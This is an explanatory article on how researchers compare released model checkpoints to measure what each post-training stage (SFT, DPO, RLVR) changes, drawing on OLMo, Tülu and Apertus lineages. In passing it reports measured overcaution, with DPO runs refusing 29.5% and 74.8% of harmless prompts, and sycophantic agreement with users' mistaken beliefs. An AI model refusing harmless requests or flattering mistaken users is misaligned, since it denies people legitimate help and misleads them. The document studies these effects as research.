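# Measuring the effects of alignment stages by comparing released model checkpoints

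## Alignment stages and the checkpoints released after them

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the preceding text. Developers build an assistant from such a network in two phases. Pretraining trains the network to predict text. Post-training, a series of much shorter steps, then trains it to answer questions, decline some requests and write in the manner its developer wants. Each post-training step is an alignment stage.

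Most developers release only the final model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), if they release any. A few also release checkpoints, the copies saved after each stage. Anyone can then run the same test on each checkpoint to see at which stage the model became more honest, more repetitive or more likely to refuse, without repeating any of the training.

### One prompt through four kinds of training

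In a school problem, a ticket costs 14 francs, children pay half, and the student has to find the total for two adults and three children, which is 49 francs.

In pretraining, the signal is simply the next token of an existing document. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ computes, the objective is to maximise

$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

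*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, trained its OLMo 3 models this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Ai2 then produced the base model with two shorter runs, one on curated mathematics, code and question-answering, and the other on long documents. The base model may solve the ticket problem, or it may continue with a second problem about bus fares, because on a worksheet one problem follows another. A base model may already have been trained on some instructions, however. Ai2 included instruction data and worked reasoning in the curated run to prepare the model for the later stages.

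Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same kind of prediction and changes the text. The data are prompts $x$ with example answers $y^*$, and the objective is to maximise

$$\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x).$$

For the ticket problem, the example might be "Two adults pay 28 francs and three children 21, so they pay 49 together." Training raises the probability of that answer in those exact words. These datasets can be large. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, counts 939,344 conversations in the SFT data of Tülu 3, Ai2's openly documented post-training project.

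Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two answers to each prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The rejected answer to the ticket problem might forget the children's discount and arrive at 70, or it might reach 49 after three paragraphs of padding. The objective is to maximise

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

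where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the new model may drift from the old one. Only the gap between the two answers counts. Both can become less likely in absolute terms so long as the rejected one falls further. For Tülu 3, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, built many of the pairs by setting answers from their own SFT checkpoint against answers from other models, so the data for this stage partly depended on the outcome of the previous one.

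Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) drops the model answers altogether. The model writes its own attempts, and a program checks each of them, here by extracting the final number and comparing it with 49. With a reward $r(x,y)$ that is positive if the check succeeds and zero otherwise, the usual objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

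where the second term, which some recipes leave out, penalises distance from the starting model. A bare "49" and a page of patient working earn the same reward. Lambert and colleagues used RLVR for mathematics and for precise instructions, both of which a program can check.

SFT, then DPO, then RLVR is a common order, but some models don't follow it. Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model family, went through RLVR before DPO, and one branch of OLMo 3 received RLVR directly on the base model.

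### Checkpoints, lineages and stage differences

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. A lineage is a chain of checkpoints in which the developer trained each from the one before, and a recipe is everything that defines the pipeline: algorithms, data, settings, the order of the stages and the rule for picking the final checkpoint. If $M_k$ is the checkpoint after stage $k$ and $S$ is its score on some test, the stage difference is

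$$\Delta_k = S(M_k)-S(M_{k-1}),$$

with the same test on both sides.

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Lambert and colleagues report that the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, scored 63.4 after SFT, 59.9 after DPO and 67.3 after RLVR. The stage difference is therefore −3.5 for DPO and +7.4 for RLVR. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model rates chat answers against those of a reference model, the differences for the same two stages were +19.4 and +1.6. Someone with only the SFT and final checkpoints would have seen MATH rise by 3.9 points and missed the drop after DPO. The cause of that drop is harder to identify, because the DPO stage introduced new data and settings as well as a new algorithm.

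### Which developers publish their stages

Four families make up most of the usable supply as of early December 2026. In the table, "8B" means eight billion parameters.

| Family | Sizes | Public checkpoints | Public data | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (Ai2, 2024) | 8B, 70B; also 405B | Base (Meta's Llama 3.1), SFT, DPO, RLVR | All alignment stages; not Meta's pretraining data | Post-training and evaluation |
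| OLMo 2 (Ai2, 2024–25) | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | Pretraining and alignment stages | Pretraining and post-training |
| OLMo 3 and 3.1 (Ai2, 2025) | 7B, 32B | Base; SFT, DPO and RLVR on separate "Think" and "Instruct" branches; RLVR alone on "RL-Zero" (7B) | Pretraining and alignment stages | Pretraining, post-training and evaluation, with training logs |
| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss institutions, October 2026) | 8B, 70B | 8B: base, SFT, RLVR, DPO, final; 70B: base, SFT, RLVR, final | Pretraining and alignment stages | Pretraining, post-training and evaluation |

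ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS lead the Apertus project. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a last stage that trains the 8B model towards a published charter of values, using a method called self-distillation policy optimization. The 70B model does not go through that stage, so its final checkpoint is the DPO checkpoint. The files are free, but users must first accept a use policy.

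Public code can omit details needed to reproduce a training run. Ai2 advertises "reproducible training recipes" on its *OLMo 2* page, and its *Open Instruct* repository holds the scripts for SFT, DPO and RLVR. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a rerun of OLMo 2's post-training with those scripts and notes that Ai2 has not published the logged configurations or the code version of its RLVR runs. The names of Ai2's experiments give learning rates of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷, while its published commands set 5 × 10⁻⁷. The rerun used the published commands, but it is unclear whether Ai2 did.

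Newer releases do not necessarily add to the list. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models with intermediate checkpoints. *Introducing Olmicro* describes only base models, which let researchers study pretraining but have no alignment stages to compare.

Ai2 made three of the four families, so the supply is also narrower than that count suggests. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models answer users who write in different varieties of a language, uses ten lineages assembled in autumn 2026, nine of them from Ai2. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) relies only on OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, which are closely related. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 7B on the Tülu 3 SFT data and post-trained the 32B model with a later version of the Tülu recipe. A result that appears in both OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 has therefore held up across two base models, but with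 recipes that are hardly independent.

Researchers who want more variety can add older or partial lineages, which makes the set somewhat less uniform. *Coopshift* (2026), on cooperation between language models, covers seven lineages with three checkpoints each: base, SFT and "aligned". "Aligned" means DPO in four lineages, including SmolLM2 and Zephyr, two small models from Hugging Face. In the other three it means different kinds of reinforcement learning, some with rewards based on human preferences, so an average over all seven combines the effects of different training methods.

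### Why most releases do not allow the comparison

Users can reach closed models only through an interface to the finished product. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download them, but usually release only a base model and a final model. Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B were released this way, so Laubrock could compare only those two checkpoints for each. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the 32B version of Qwen3 doesn't have a public base model.

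With only a base and a final model, a researcher can measure the overall effect of post-training but not the effect of each stage. Large changes in opposite directions can cancel, as partly happened with the MATH score in Tülu 3. The comparison also doesn't show how many stages there were. Post-training data are even scarcer than intermediate checkpoints. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, had public post-training data. With these data, researchers can go beyond comparing checkpoints and look for the causes of a change. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the interpretability company Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test fixes.

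So studies keep using the same few models. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested whether 77 models judge similarity between concepts as people do, but they could follow the alignment stages in only three groups of models. They reported that SFT and DPO appeared to bring the judgments closer to human ones and that RLVR appeared to have less effect. They called this a qualitative observation because they had too few checkpoints for a systematic analysis.

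### Two designs

A checkpoint comparison measures differences between stages using released checkpoints, without further training. In a controlled re-alignment, researchers rerun one or more alignment stages, changing one factor and holding the rest fixed. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) takes the second approach, comparing 51 post-training algorithms on one model family, Qwen 2.5. It uses the same data, optimizer and learning-rate schedule for each, so that only the loss function (the formula that training minimises) varies.

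Laubrock used both released checkpoints and retraining to study how post-training affects a model's ability to tell human from AI-written text. Comparing released checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 showed that the change occurred at the SFT stage, but not whether labelled examples in the SFT data can determine its direction. To test this, Laubrock retrained the OLMo 2 7B base model under five conditions that shared the same 20,000 conversations and differed only in a small set of added authorship judgments. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages but inverted them on chat messages. This showed that labelled examples can determine the direction of the change, but the retraining data was only about 2% of the size of the original SFT dataset, so the effect of the same examples in the full mixture remains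 unknown.

Cost is the plainest reason to begin with released checkpoints. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, give the GPU time for OLMo 3's final post-training runs, leaving out an SFT stage that the branches share:

| Model | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 4,169 |
| 7B Think | 10,046 |
| 32B Instruct | 7,128 |
| 32B Think | 96,561 |

At two dollars per GPU-hour, the price that Ettinger and colleagues assume, a single run of the cheapest of these costs about $8,300, and a single run of the most expensive costs about $193,000. Comparing two variants of the 7B Instruct recipe with three random seeds each would take six runs, or about 25,000 GPU-hours. These figures exclude the search for good settings. In every post-training stage, Ai2 used more than 91% of its computing for development rather than the final run. Copying the published settings avoids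 most of this search, but a team that changes the loss or the data may have to repeat part of it, because Ai2 tuned its learning rates for the original combination. Testing a finished 7B checkpoint can be done on a single GPU.

Released checkpoints also reflect full-scale training recipes, with hundreds of thousands of conversations and long reinforcement-learning runs that few university groups could repeat. The last checkpoint in a lineage is a model that people download, while a retrained replica is only a stand-in for one. However, the most capable and most widely used assistants are closed, so findings from OLMo or Apertus apply to them only by analogy.

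### What a stage can affect downstream

The score in a stage difference can come from the checkpoint's own answers or from something researchers build on the checkpoint. In the second case, the stage may help or harm in ways its developers never tested.

A reward model scores answers, usually so that another model can learn from the scores, and developers normally train it from an existing language model. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) studied which checkpoint makes the best starting point. They trained one reward model from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and one from each of the three Tülu 3 checkpoints descended from it, using the same preference data and searching for a suitable learning rate for each. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs, where the score is the percentage of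 pairs in which the reward model rates the better answer higher.

| Starting checkpoint | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 79.1 | 64.7 | 72.9 |
| SFT | 85.8 | 84.9 | 84.2 |
| DPO | 80.1 | 82.3 | 81.6 |
| RLVR (final) | 78.5 | 83.5 | 80.2 |

SFT raised the reasoning score by 6.7 points. DPO then lowered it by 5.7 points and RLVR by another 1.6, which left the final checkpoint slightly below the base model. The overall score kept most of its gain, largely because of safety. Starting from the final Tülu 3 model would have produced a worse reward model than starting from the SFT checkpoint.

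The loss after RLVR seems odd, since that stage trained the model on mathematics. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the make-up of the test may explain it, because only 31% of the reasoning pairs concern mathematics and the rest concern code. They don't settle the question, and the evidence comes from a single lineage. Their other results also give reason to doubt that stages after SFT always harm reasoning. A reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta made from the same base model, scored 84.7 on reasoning, nearly as high as the one built from the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint. Meta's later stages may have done no harm, or its SFT stage may have produced a larger gain to begin with, but outsiders cannot tell which without Meta's intermediate checkpoints.

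## What the difference between two released checkpoints measures

A reward model built on the Tülu 3 DPO checkpoint scored lower than one built on the SFT checkpoint before it. The two checkpoints differ because of everything Ai2 did between saving one and saving the other, so the lower score doesn't by itself show that the DPO algorithm is bad for reward models.

### A stage is a bundle

To get from one checkpoint to the next, a developer runs an algorithm on a dataset, with particular settings, from particular starting weights, and with a random seed that fixes such things as the order of the examples. Often the developer does this several times and keeps one result. In symbols,

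$$M_k = T(a_k, d_k, h_k, M_{k-1}, z_k, r_k),$$

where $a$ is the algorithm, $d$ the data, $h$ the settings, $M_{k-1}$ the starting weights, $z$ the seed and $r$ the rule for selecting the checkpoint. Written out in full, the stage difference is then

$$\Delta_k = S\big(T(a_k, d_k, h_k, M_{k-1}, z_k, r_k)\big) - S(M_{k-1}).$$

"DPO" names one of the six inputs to $T$.

The difference between two released checkpoints also reflects how the developers selected what to release, which is easy to overlook. For the SFT stage of OLMo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues trained with several learning rates, compared the candidates on their test suite, and asked each one a series of informal questions. They then averaged the weights of two candidates trained with different learning rates, so the released SFT checkpoint is not the end of any single training run.

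The inputs also depend on one another. For the 7B model's RLVR stage, Ai2 had the starting checkpoint attempt each problem eight times and dropped the problems it solved more than 62.5% of the time. A different starting checkpoint would have produced a different dataset. Running "the same RLVR stage" on another model could therefore mean reusing the same problems or reapplying the same filter, which are different experiments.

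### Why it helps that the starting model is frozen

Researchers who study people have good reason to distrust before-and-after comparisons with no control group. *Evaluating the effectiveness of a digital education programme for Swedish municipal politicians* compared politicians' self-rated knowledge before and after a course on elder care. The politicians may also have learned from care staff, managers and relatives in the meantime, and from the first questionnaire itself. *Treating Target Behaviors of Autistic Individuals With Applied Behavior Analysis* lists seven threats to studies of this kind: outside events, maturation, the effect of taking a test, changes in the measuring instrument, extreme scores moving towards the mean, selection, and drop-out.

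The statistician Paul Holland gave the underlying difficulty its usual name. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment $t$, relative to a control $c$, on a unit $u$ as

$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u),$$

the response of that unit under the treatment minus the response of the same unit under the control. His "fundamental problem of causal inference" is that nobody can observe both. A fourth-grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend it on the old one.

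An earlier score can stand in for the missing response if two assumptions hold, which Holland calls temporal stability and causal transience. Temporal stability means that the response under the control doesn't depend on when the researcher measures it. Causal transience means that exposure to the control, including the measurement itself, doesn't change the later response. Both assumptions are implausible for a child over a school year but close to trivial for a saved checkpoint, because its weights don't change on disk and answering a test doesn't alter them. The developer trains a copy and keeps the original, so a researcher can give the treated and untreated units the same test.

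In Holland's terms, $u$ is the checkpoint $M_{k-1}$, $t$ is the stage as the developer ran it, and $c$ is no further training. The stage difference is the effect of $t$ on $u$, apart from sampling error in the test. It is therefore good evidence of what this run did to this model, but it gives no information about run-to-run variance, which is how much the result would vary with other seeds.

Comparing finished products from different companies cannot separate the effects of post-training from other differences between the models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that this is because closed models are released without their base models.

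Some of the old threats recur in another form, most commonly as a change in the instrument. Ai2 ships the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Think with different default system prompts (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tested how strongly each checkpoint favours one solution when several would do. When each checkpoint ran with its own default prompt, the share of answers that used the most common solution changed between SFT and DPO. The study then ran both checkpoints with both prompts. Switching to the DPO prompt alone raised that share by 4.22 percentage points on average, and with the prompt held fixed, the tests no longer supported a difference between the checkpoints.

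Checkpoints can also drop out of a comparison. The same study was meant to include the OLMo 3 base model and two RL-Zero checkpoints, but left them out because only 7 to 17% of their outputs were valid. Regression to the mean can appear when researchers choose test items by how a checkpoint did on them. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tracked instruction-following cases that OLMo 3 7B Think failed after its first 1,000 SFT steps. A later checkpoint that was no better overall would still pass some of those cases and fail some cases that the early checkpoint had passed. All of these are faults of testing, and careful testing can remove or at least expose them.

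### The effect is relative to stopping

Holland argues that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Comparing the checkpoints released before and after a training stage measures the stage's effect relative to stopping training, but developers often have a different alternative in mind.

Ettinger and colleagues started with a development version of their 7B SFT checkpoint, which averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks, and trained it further in two ways. DPO on pairs of answers from a strong model (Qwen3 32B) and a very weak one (Qwen3 0.6B) raised the average to 72.9. SFT on the strong model's answers alone lowered it to 64.5. DPO therefore scored 2.6 points higher than no further training and 8.4 points higher than more SFT on the same preferred answers. Someone with only the released checkpoints can estimate the first difference but not the second.

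Even the 8.4-point gain can't be attributed to the algorithm alone. DPO requires rejected answers, so switching from SFT to DPO also added the weak model's output to the training data. Ettinger and colleagues credit the gain to the contrast between the two sets of answers. Separating the effect of the data from that of the algorithm requires further experiments that keep the data as constant as the two methods allow.

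### One DPO run is one version of DPO

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a treatment has several versions. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) uses the example of surgery by different surgeons. Writing $Y(\text{surgery})$ for a patient's outcome assumes that the outcome is the same whoever operates. If it isn't, the notation needs a second argument, $Y(a, k)$, for treatment $a$ delivered in version $k$, and "the effect of surgery" has no single value until someone specifies the surgeon or mix of surgeons. The version may matter for one outcome and not for another.

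Two DPO runs can produce very different models even when their preference pairs are built the same way. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports two such runs on a Llama model, which produced models that refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless prompts. The runs were labeled by whether harmless or harmful examples came first in the file, but the study did not control the order in which training used them, and it had only one seed for each run. The paper therefore does not attribute the gap to order. If a developer had released only one of these checkpoints, an outsider would have concluded that the DPO model was either moderately cautious or nearly unusable, depending on which one was released.

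An average over versions is sometimes what people need. VanderWeele and Hernan give the example of a patient who must decide whether to have surgery but cannot choose the surgeon, so the average over surgeons may be the relevant figure. A developer designing a new DPO run, however, chooses the data and settings, so an average over the runs that a few laboratories happened to publish is of limited use.

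Pooling checkpoints from different lineages can also subtract one stage's effect from another's. Suppose a researcher estimates the effect of "one more alignment stage" by sorting OLMo 3 checkpoints by the number of stages behind them. An RL-Zero checkpoint has one stage, RLVR. The DPO checkpoint on the Think branch has two, SFT and DPO. Subtracting the one-stage score from the two-stage score gives the effect of SFT and DPO together minus the effect of RLVR, so a larger benefit from RLVR makes the extra stage look worse. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a treatment variable adds up several sub-treatments, its estimated effect can give some of them negative weight, even if the treatment is randomly assigned. Stage differences within one lineage avoid the problem, because each checkpoint has been through all the training the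 previous one had.

*Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (Yoshikawa and Kawano, 2026) proposes a mixture model that estimates contrasts between versions of a treatment when the data don't record which version each unit received. Such models need many treated units, but only a handful of released lineages exist.

### Credit depends on order

In an invented example, a base model scores 20 on a test. It scores 50 after SFT alone, 40 after DPO alone, and 55 after both, in either order.

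| Order | Points gained at SFT | Points gained at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO (released) | 30 | 5 |
| DPO, then SFT | 15 | 20 |
| Average of the two orders | 22.5 | 12.5 |

From the released checkpoints, SFT appears to add six times as much as DPO (30 points versus 5). If DPO ran first, it would add 20 points and SFT would add 15. The order matters because either stage could supply the same 15 points ($50 + 40 - 20 - 55 = 15$), which count toward whichever stage runs first.

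The averages in the last row are Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. For stage $i$ out of $n$, with $v(C)$ the score after the set of stages $C$,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\not\ni i}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big].$$

The values always add up to the total gain, here 35 points. They split the credit fairly but don't describe any model that exists, since no run in the example gains 12.5 points from DPO. Computing them also takes many training runs. Three stages give seven non-empty sets to train, or 15 possible sequences if the order affects the final model. A released SFT–DPO–RLVR lineage contains three of these sequences.

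How realistic is the assumption that both orders end at 55? For stages that use the same algorithm on different data, it may not be far off. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, show why in an idealised case. A DPO-type loss depends only on how much more probable the new model makes each answer than its reference model did. If training reaches the exact optimum, each data source $i$ therefore multiplies the probability of an answer $y$ by a factor $e^{f_i(x,y)}$ that does not depend on where training started. After several sources,

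$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i f_i(x,y)\Big),$$

and a sum is the same in any order. Real training stops short of the optimum, so Tamine and colleagues also tested the prediction, with nine sources of preference data and four base models. Changing the order shifted the models' preferences between answers by no more than twice as much as retraining with a new seed did.

This is decent evidence that order isn't a concern in every case. But it doesn't make the attribution reliable, because in the invented example both orders produce the same final model and the credit given to each stage still changes.

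Different training algorithms can produce different final models. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They varied the share of training examples that gave each group's answer, then measured amplification, which is how far the model's leaning exceeded the imbalance in the data. For example, if 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer and the model took the Democratic side in 85% of the cases where it took either side, amplification would be 15 percentage points.

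The combined effect of DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method common in RLVR, depended on their order in this experiment. All models had SFT first. Following it with DPO and then GRPO produced the least amplification of the five sequences in the study, while GRPO and then DPO produced strong amplification. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers hardly vary, which leaves GRPO with few differences in reward to learn from.

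Ai2 has published results for OLMo 3 7B Think that are similar to the invented example. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Stages | Average of ten benchmarks | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

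RLVR added 1.8 points on average after SFT and 1.4 after DPO, so the gains from DPO and RLVR overlap only a little here. The effect varies more on individual benchmarks. On GPQA, RLVR lowered the score by 3.1 points after SFT and raised it by 1.6 after DPO, though I would not conclude much from that reversal.

Each score comes from one evaluation run, and the released final model averaged only 46.2 on GPQA over three runs. Ai2 also filtered the RLVR problems separately for each starting checkpoint, so the two RLVR stages did not use identical data. The table has no model that went through RLVR before DPO.

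Researchers who have only the released checkpoints face the same ambiguity, without extra training runs to help resolve it. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* found that SFT changed OLMo 3's behaviour on its failure cases more than RLVR did. The paper suggests this could be because SFT trains instruction-following more directly, or because SFT came first and left less for RLVR to correct. Comparing checkpoints from this lineage cannot show which explanation is right.

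### Other models and other histories

A stage difference describes the stage's effect on one starting checkpoint. To apply it to another, a researcher needs what Holland calls the assumption of constant effect, that the treatment changes every unit by the same amount. He notes that researchers can partly check this assumption by estimating the effect in different groups. If the estimates differ, the assumption is false.

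Released lineages allow that check, and the results so far count against the assumption. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how widely OLMo 2 models spread their probability over possible continuations of a story. Its results suggest that the effects of SFT and DPO on this spread depend on the training recipe and model size. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, DPO after SFT moved different models in opposite directions.

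The effect of a training stage depends on the model's earlier training as well as its size. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a stronger teacher model grades every token. They trained the same 4B base model with either a short SFT stage or RLVR, then distilled each version from the same teacher. The SFT version improved steadily during distillation and reached 35.4% on a set of mathematics and science tests, while the RLVR version fell from 38.5% to 28.4%. If only the RLVR version's checkpoints had been released, comparing them before and after distillation would have shown a ten-point drop without indicating that the earlier RLVR stage was responsible.

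A stage can therefore have good or bad effects that its own stage difference leaves out. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a variant of SFT that corrects for the mismatch between fixed example answers and the model's own later attempts. After the same reinforcement learning, models that started from this variant had a first-attempt success rate 18 percentage points higher than models that started from ordinary SFT. That benefit would appear in the stage difference for reinforcement learning, although the SFT stage produced it.

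### The same change can have several causes inside the model

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists internal changes that could explain why a model agrees less often with users' mistaken beliefs after an alignment stage. Training may have removed the mechanism behind the agreement, built a competing one, or changed how the model represents the behaviour. It may also have left the mechanism and representation intact but made the relevant internal states rarer or weakened their influence on the output. The distinction matters for safety because a mechanism that is still there might become active again under other prompts or after more training.

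Examining a model's internal activity at each checkpoint can narrow the possible explanations for a change in its behavior, but may not identify the right one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, on the four checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. Failures to recall information from the prompt fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after SFT, then to 49 and 48 at the two later checkpoints. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after SFT and then levelled off. The study reports only that the largest measured change came at SFT. SFT may have created the internal representation, or the base model may already have had the information in a form that the probe read less well.

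### Matching the design to the question

| Question | Design | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How does this released model behave, and what did its last stage change? | Checkpoint comparison | Behaviour with other prompts, tools and users |
| At which stage did a behaviour appear? | Checkpoint comparison along the whole lineage | Whether it would have appeared there in another order |
| Did the algorithm cause it? | Controlled re-alignment with the same data and starting weights | Whether the result holds at full scale |
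| What will a new recipe do? | Controlled re-alignment on the intended base model, with released lineages as a check | Interactions that the trial runs did not include |

The bundle of changes between two released checkpoints is useful for an audit, because an auditor wants to know what the published weights do. That includes any side effects of averaging two checkpoints or filtering the data, which a cleaner replica would lack. However, tests of the weights alone cannot reveal differences in behaviour that come from how a model is deployed. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical services that run on identical weights but behave differently. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about medications and allergies first.

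Released lineages are most useful for locating a change, particularly for ruling stages out. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether OLMo 3 models give less weight to a source whose statistics are fabricated. On a scale where zero means no discrimination, the models scored 0.02 after SFT, 0.02 after DPO, and 0.05 and 0.06 after two versions of RLVR. The weakness was present before preference training and reinforcement learning, so neither introduced it. The comparison can't show whether SFT did, because it has no score for the base model.

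Crediting an effect to an algorithm requires retraining, because only retraining holds the other inputs fixed. The serious objection is that a small re-run may not represent the full recipe. Liu and colleagues trained on reworded versions of at most 200 survey questions, while the SFT data for OLMo 3 Think contain about 2.3 million examples. A small run can also rank algorithms differently from a larger one. *From SFT to RL* (2026) compared DPO with ORPO, another preference-training method, for detecting security flaws in code. ORPO did better after one epoch of SFT (one pass through the data), but DPO overtook it after more SFT. A team that ran only one epoch would have chosen the wrong algorithm for the full recipe, even with a well-controlled experiment.

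Developers face this problem too, and they use small trials to design training recipes despite the trials' faults. Ai2 found reinforcement learning too slow and expensive to test every choice, so it tested individual datasets for 500 to 1,000 steps on an intermediate SFT checkpoint. It then reused the mixture it had developed for the 7B model on the 32B model.

Predicting the effect of a new recipe is harder than locating a change or attributing it to an algorithm, because the recipe's parts may interact in ways that didn't occur in the training of any existing checkpoint. Acikgoz and colleagues first varied the preparation of the student and the teacher separately, then combined the two improvements. Accuracy after distillation rose from 29.2% to 43.8%, with the same number of distillation steps but extra training beforehand. The separate experiments gave them a good guess about the result,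 but they had to train the combination to find out. Released lineages can suggest which stage to vary and, after a small trial, show whether the same pattern appears in models trained at full scale.

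## Choosing checkpoints and confirming what separates them

A stage difference assumes that the developer trained the second checkpoint from the first. Names on a download page are weak evidence for that. A model called "Instruct-SFT" may descend from another SFT model, and models called "SFT" and "DPO" may come from organisations that never used each other's weights. Researchers can check the lineage before they run any test:

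1. Read the model card and the technical report. The card is the description page that accompanies the weights. On Hugging Face, the site that hosts most of these models, it usually opens with metadata that include the parent model.
2. Confirm the parent from a second source, such as the parent's own card or the training script.
3. Record the organisation, repository and exact revision of both checkpoints.
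4. Compare the two sets of weights.
5. List everything the developer changed between them.

### The OLMo 3 7B family tree

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested 13 OLMo 3 checkpoints, each with seven billion parameters. Each line below lists checkpoints from parent to child.

```
Base
├── Think-SFT
│   ├── Think-DPO ─── Think (RLVR)
│   └── Instruct-SFT ─── Instruct-DPO ─── Instruct (RLVR)
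└── RL-Zero (RLVR only, six separate models)
      OLMo 3:   Math, Code, IF, General
      OLMo 3.1: Math, Code
```

Thirteen checkpoints make 78 possible pairs, but only 12 of those are a parent and its child.

Ai2 started its Instruct branch from Think-SFT rather than from the base model. Ettinger and colleagues trained a development version of Instruct-SFT both ways, and it averaged 47.8 over ten benchmarks when it started from a thinking model and 44.5 when it did not. The resulting model writes short answers with no leftover thinking traces, so readers can't tell from its output that it was trained from Think-SFT.

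Choosing the wrong parent can reverse the sign of a result. On MATH, Instruct-SFT scored 65.1 and its parent, Think-SFT, scored 94.4, a stage difference of −29.3. The base model scored 40.0 in Ai2's separate test suite for base models. Compared with that score, the same stage appears to add about 25 points, though this figure is rough because the two suites prompt models differently. The sign also reverses for output diversity, since Instruct-SFT gives less varied answers than the base model but more varied ones than Think-SFT.

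The final Instruct model therefore went through four alignment stages, two of them SFT, while the final Think model went through three. Comparing the two branches doesn't show the effect of changing only the dataset. Karouzos and colleagues describe the branches as sharing a recipe, but they point out that their Instruct-SFT results partly reflect the retraining of Think-SFT.

### Model cards can skip a generation

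Ai2's model cards are accurate about the Think branch but misleading about the Instruct branch. *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think DPO* correctly lists Think-SFT as the parent in its metadata and identifies the preference dataset. As of December 2025, the metadata in *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B Instruct SFT* listed the base model as the parent. The stage table in the base model's card, *Olmo 3 1025 7B*, also puts Instruct-SFT directly below the base, and only the technical report corrects this.

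Zephyr 7B β has a similar gap. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β* describes it as a fine-tuned version of the base model Mistral 7B v0.1, trained with DPO, so a reader could reasonably conclude that DPO ran directly on the base model. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Mistral 7B SFT β* shows that the team first ran SFT on a set of chat conversations, and then trained Zephyr from that checkpoint.

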